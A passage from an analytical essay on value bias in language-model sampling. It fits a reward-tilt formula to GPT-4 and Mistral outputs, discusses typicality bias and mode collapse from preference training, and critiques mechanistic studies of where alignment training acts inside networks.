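Adding ten hours to a number makes it about 31% less likely, relative to its frequency, when low numbers are good, but only 8% more likely when high numbers are good.

Without further fitting, the formula predicts that lowering the temperature narrows a tilted bell curve but leaves its mean in place. This is consistent with GPT-4's means, which were nearly unchanged at temperature zero.

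### Why one symmetric rule fails

If GPT-4 gave a fixed reward for each step up in grade, the two shifts should be nearly equal. The grades climb from D- to A+ over about 55 hours when high is good and about 54 hours when low is good, so the average slope is about a fifth of a grade per hour in both versions. But the fitted slopes differ by a factor of five.

The unequal grades can explain some of the lopsidedness, but not most of it. The low-is-good prompt had 26 A entries, and the high-is-good prompt had 10. If only the A grades matter, GPT-4 would have to make each A entry about 4.2 times as likely as its frequency alone would to lower the mean by 8.5 hours. The same factor should raise the mean by about 6.4 hours when high is good, but the actual rise was 1.7 hours.

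Two rewards may also act at once. Rewards add in the exponent, so for a bell curve their shifts add too. GPT-4's results fit a push of 5.1 hours towards the better grades plus a downward push of 3.4 hours in both versions. For Mistral 7B, the corresponding pushes are about 4 hours towards the better grades and 5 hours upwards. But two free parameters can always fit two observed shifts, so the fit doesn't show that both rewards exist, and the control prompt showed no general push in GPT-4. If the second push exists, it probably comes from the sentences about health.

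The list with two peaks allows a better test, because the slopes are already fixed. The predictions below assume that two thirds of the hours belong to the lower peak, as the stated mean of 45 requires:

| Grading | Mean predicted by the tilt | GPT-4's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low is good | 38.2 | 41.3 |
| High is good | 46.7 | 47.4 |

The tilt predicts the direction of both shifts correctly and nearly the right size when high is good, but it predicts nearly twice the actual fall when low is good. GPT-4's shifts were also much closer in size on this list, at 3.8 hours down and 2.5 hours up. So even separate slopes for the two gradings don't carry over well from one list to the other.

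Sivaprasad and colleagues also ran a version that treats both directions alike, giving the best grade to one number and lower grades to numbers further away on either side. They moved the best-graded number through eight positions, for lists centred on 45, 145 and so on up to 845. The samples consistently shifted from the centre of the list towards the best-graded number. Under a tilt, this shift should grow as the best-graded number moves away from the centre, then level off once nearly the whole list lies on one side of that number. Fitting that curve to the samples would be a stricter test than fitting one slope to one shift.

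Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that preference training caused the shift. Glubbing is a made-up activity whose grades came from the prompt, so no rater ever rewarded a low number of glubbing hours. The formula also has the same form as Bear and colleagues' product of frequency and goodness, with e^(reward/β) as the goodness, and their volunteers were people who had no RLHF. At most, preference training could have taught GPT-4 a general habit of giving weight to whatever a prompt describes as healthy. In that case, a base model should shift less than its tuned version when given the same graded list.

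For television, raters could in principle have supplied the reward by preferring answers with sensible amounts. But they also reward accuracy. If a rater checks answers against the real average, those that match it get the highest reward, and training should pull the sample back from the ideal. The formula describes how a given reward changes the samples, but it can't show which reward the raters gave.

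### A preference for typical answers

Raters may also favour answers just because they sound familiar. *Verbalized Sampling*, the research behind The Decoder's article on repetitive jokes, calls this typicality bias. It models the reward as

r(y) = true quality + w × log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the answer in a base model and w is how much raters care about typicality. To estimate w, *Verbalized Sampling* compares the helpfulness ratings of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The estimate is 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplies the probabilities and 0.65 when the base model GLM 4.5 does. Both are far from zero. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or tone, so if typical answers are also better written, some of this "bias" is good judgement.

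Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × e^(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + w/β

Only the first factor matters among equally good answers, and it works like a temperature of 1/γ. When w is 0.57, γ is 1.57 if β is 1 and 6.7 if β is 0.1. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimates of w use the average log probability per token rather than the log probability of the whole answer.

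Sharpening does very different things to symmetric and skewed quantities. The table applies it to the glubbing bell curve and to the earlier skewed example, which had a median of 5 and a mean of 6.9:

| γ | Bell curve: mean | Bell curve: standard deviation | Skewed quantity: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 45 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 45 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| no limit | 45 | 0 | 2.6 |

If the ideal for the skewed quantity is 2, a model that only favours common answers, with a γ of 2, still has a normalised alpha of 0.54. Typicality bias is therefore a serious alternative explanation for everyday quantities with long upper tails and low ideals.

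Sharpening can't explain the glubbing shifts, because it leaves the mean of a symmetric list at 45 whatever the grades are. On the two-peaked list, sharpening with a γ of 2 would turn the lower peak's two-to-one advantage into four to one and pull the mean down to 41, but GPT-4's mean in the control condition was 44.95.

Typicality bias affects preference training in particular. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers. Depending on the model and dataset, the answers can be too uniform or too varied, and fine-tuning can move them towards the right amount of variety in either case. The paper also notes that a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove typicality bias, since the bias is part of what raters prefer.

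The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask for several answers with their probabilities instead of one. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. It also suggests a test for value bias. A researcher could ask for a distribution of television hours in one conversation and a single sample in another. Typicality is enough to explain a sample at the peak of the stated distribution, but if the sample is shifted from the peak toward the ideal, something else is influencing it.

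### Where preference training changes the network

The comparison so far covers only outputs. Two studies look at what preference training does inside a network, using whole written answers rather than sampled numbers.

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 80 prompts that each had an answer people had preferred and one they had rejected. Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the tuned model's and measured the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The effect on this difference was concentrated in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16. At layer 9, copying only the four main components of the tuned activations had about the same effect as copying everything.

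Chaudhury concludes that preference training works through a few directions in a few layers, but the paper describes the tuned model in one place as the product of supervised fine-tuning and elsewhere as preference-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the change. Also, a regression meant to confirm the role of layer 8 gave it a coefficient of −0.18. Taken literally, this means the gain was smaller where the two models differed more at that layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference produces the gain.

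Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods of preference training on three small models. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the activations at the end of the rejected answer from those at the end of the preferred one. They then trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the same differences with the sign reversed. The probe performed best in the early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model.

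The methods had different effects on the signal. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, made preferred and rejected answers easiest to separate. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, also made them easier to separate. PPO, the classic algorithm for RLHF, left the signal about the same. DPO made it harder to read in Llama and Qwen, as did ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. ORPO also did general damage, lowering Llama's score on a test of conversation from 6.33 to 2.12, while DPO raised it slightly to 6.45.

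The DPO result seems to conflict with the OLMo-2 result, where DPO strengthened valence's influence on choices. But a probe measures how easily a signal can be read, not how much the network uses it, and DPO could change the two in opposite directions. The experiments also had different starting points. Sinha and colleagues' "base" models had already gone through instruction tuning, so their results concern what further preference training adds. They also adjusted only the attention matrices, so their results exclude any changes that full training would make in the MLPs.

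### Preferred and rejected answers

Subtracting the activations for rejected answers from those for preferred answers gives a direction, much as subtracting the activations for pain prompts from those for pleasure prompts does. If this direction represents what training rewards, it might encode the reward in the tilt formula in a form the network can use.

Chaudhury tested such directions by patching. Activations from the tuned model's run on the preferred answer raised the margin for that answer, as did the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' activations, while activations from the rejected answer lowered the margin. Chaudhury takes this as evidence of a directed reward signal.

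A simpler explanation is that activations from an answer also carry its wording, so copying them into another run could make the same words more likely, regardless of the answer's quality. The effect was large, with full patching at layer 9 changing the log-probability margin by about 160, a factor of e^160 in the odds. Averaging a direction over many pairs and testing it on new ones would avoid the problem with wording.

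Sinha and colleagues' probes learn from many pairs, so they don't depend on the wording of one answer. They could still detect length or style if raters favoured longer or more polished answers. An answer of "10 hours" could also be correct, clear and helpful even if 10 hours is not a good amount of television to watch. Before using a probe's direction to explain value bias, researchers would need to show that it gives 1 hour a higher reading than 10 hours in the middle of a sample.

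### From layers to sampled numbers

Neither study measures sampled quantities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) comes closer. It examines models that stand in for survey respondents, where each call should be one draw from a population, and finds that they fail to spread their answers out. The failure is already visible in the logits, so the software that picks the token doesn't cause it, and the paper links it to training for instruction following. However, this failure is different from a shift towards an ideal, and none of the three studies follows such a shift through a network.

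A researcher could combine their methods to do so. For the bare television question, the first step would be to compute the probability of every plausible number in a base model and in its tuned version, which gives a mean and a spread for each model without sampling. Patching the tuned activations into the base model one layer at a time would then show which layers move the mean towards the ideal and which only narrow the spread. The test would also need to include quantities with high ideals to separate the two effects.
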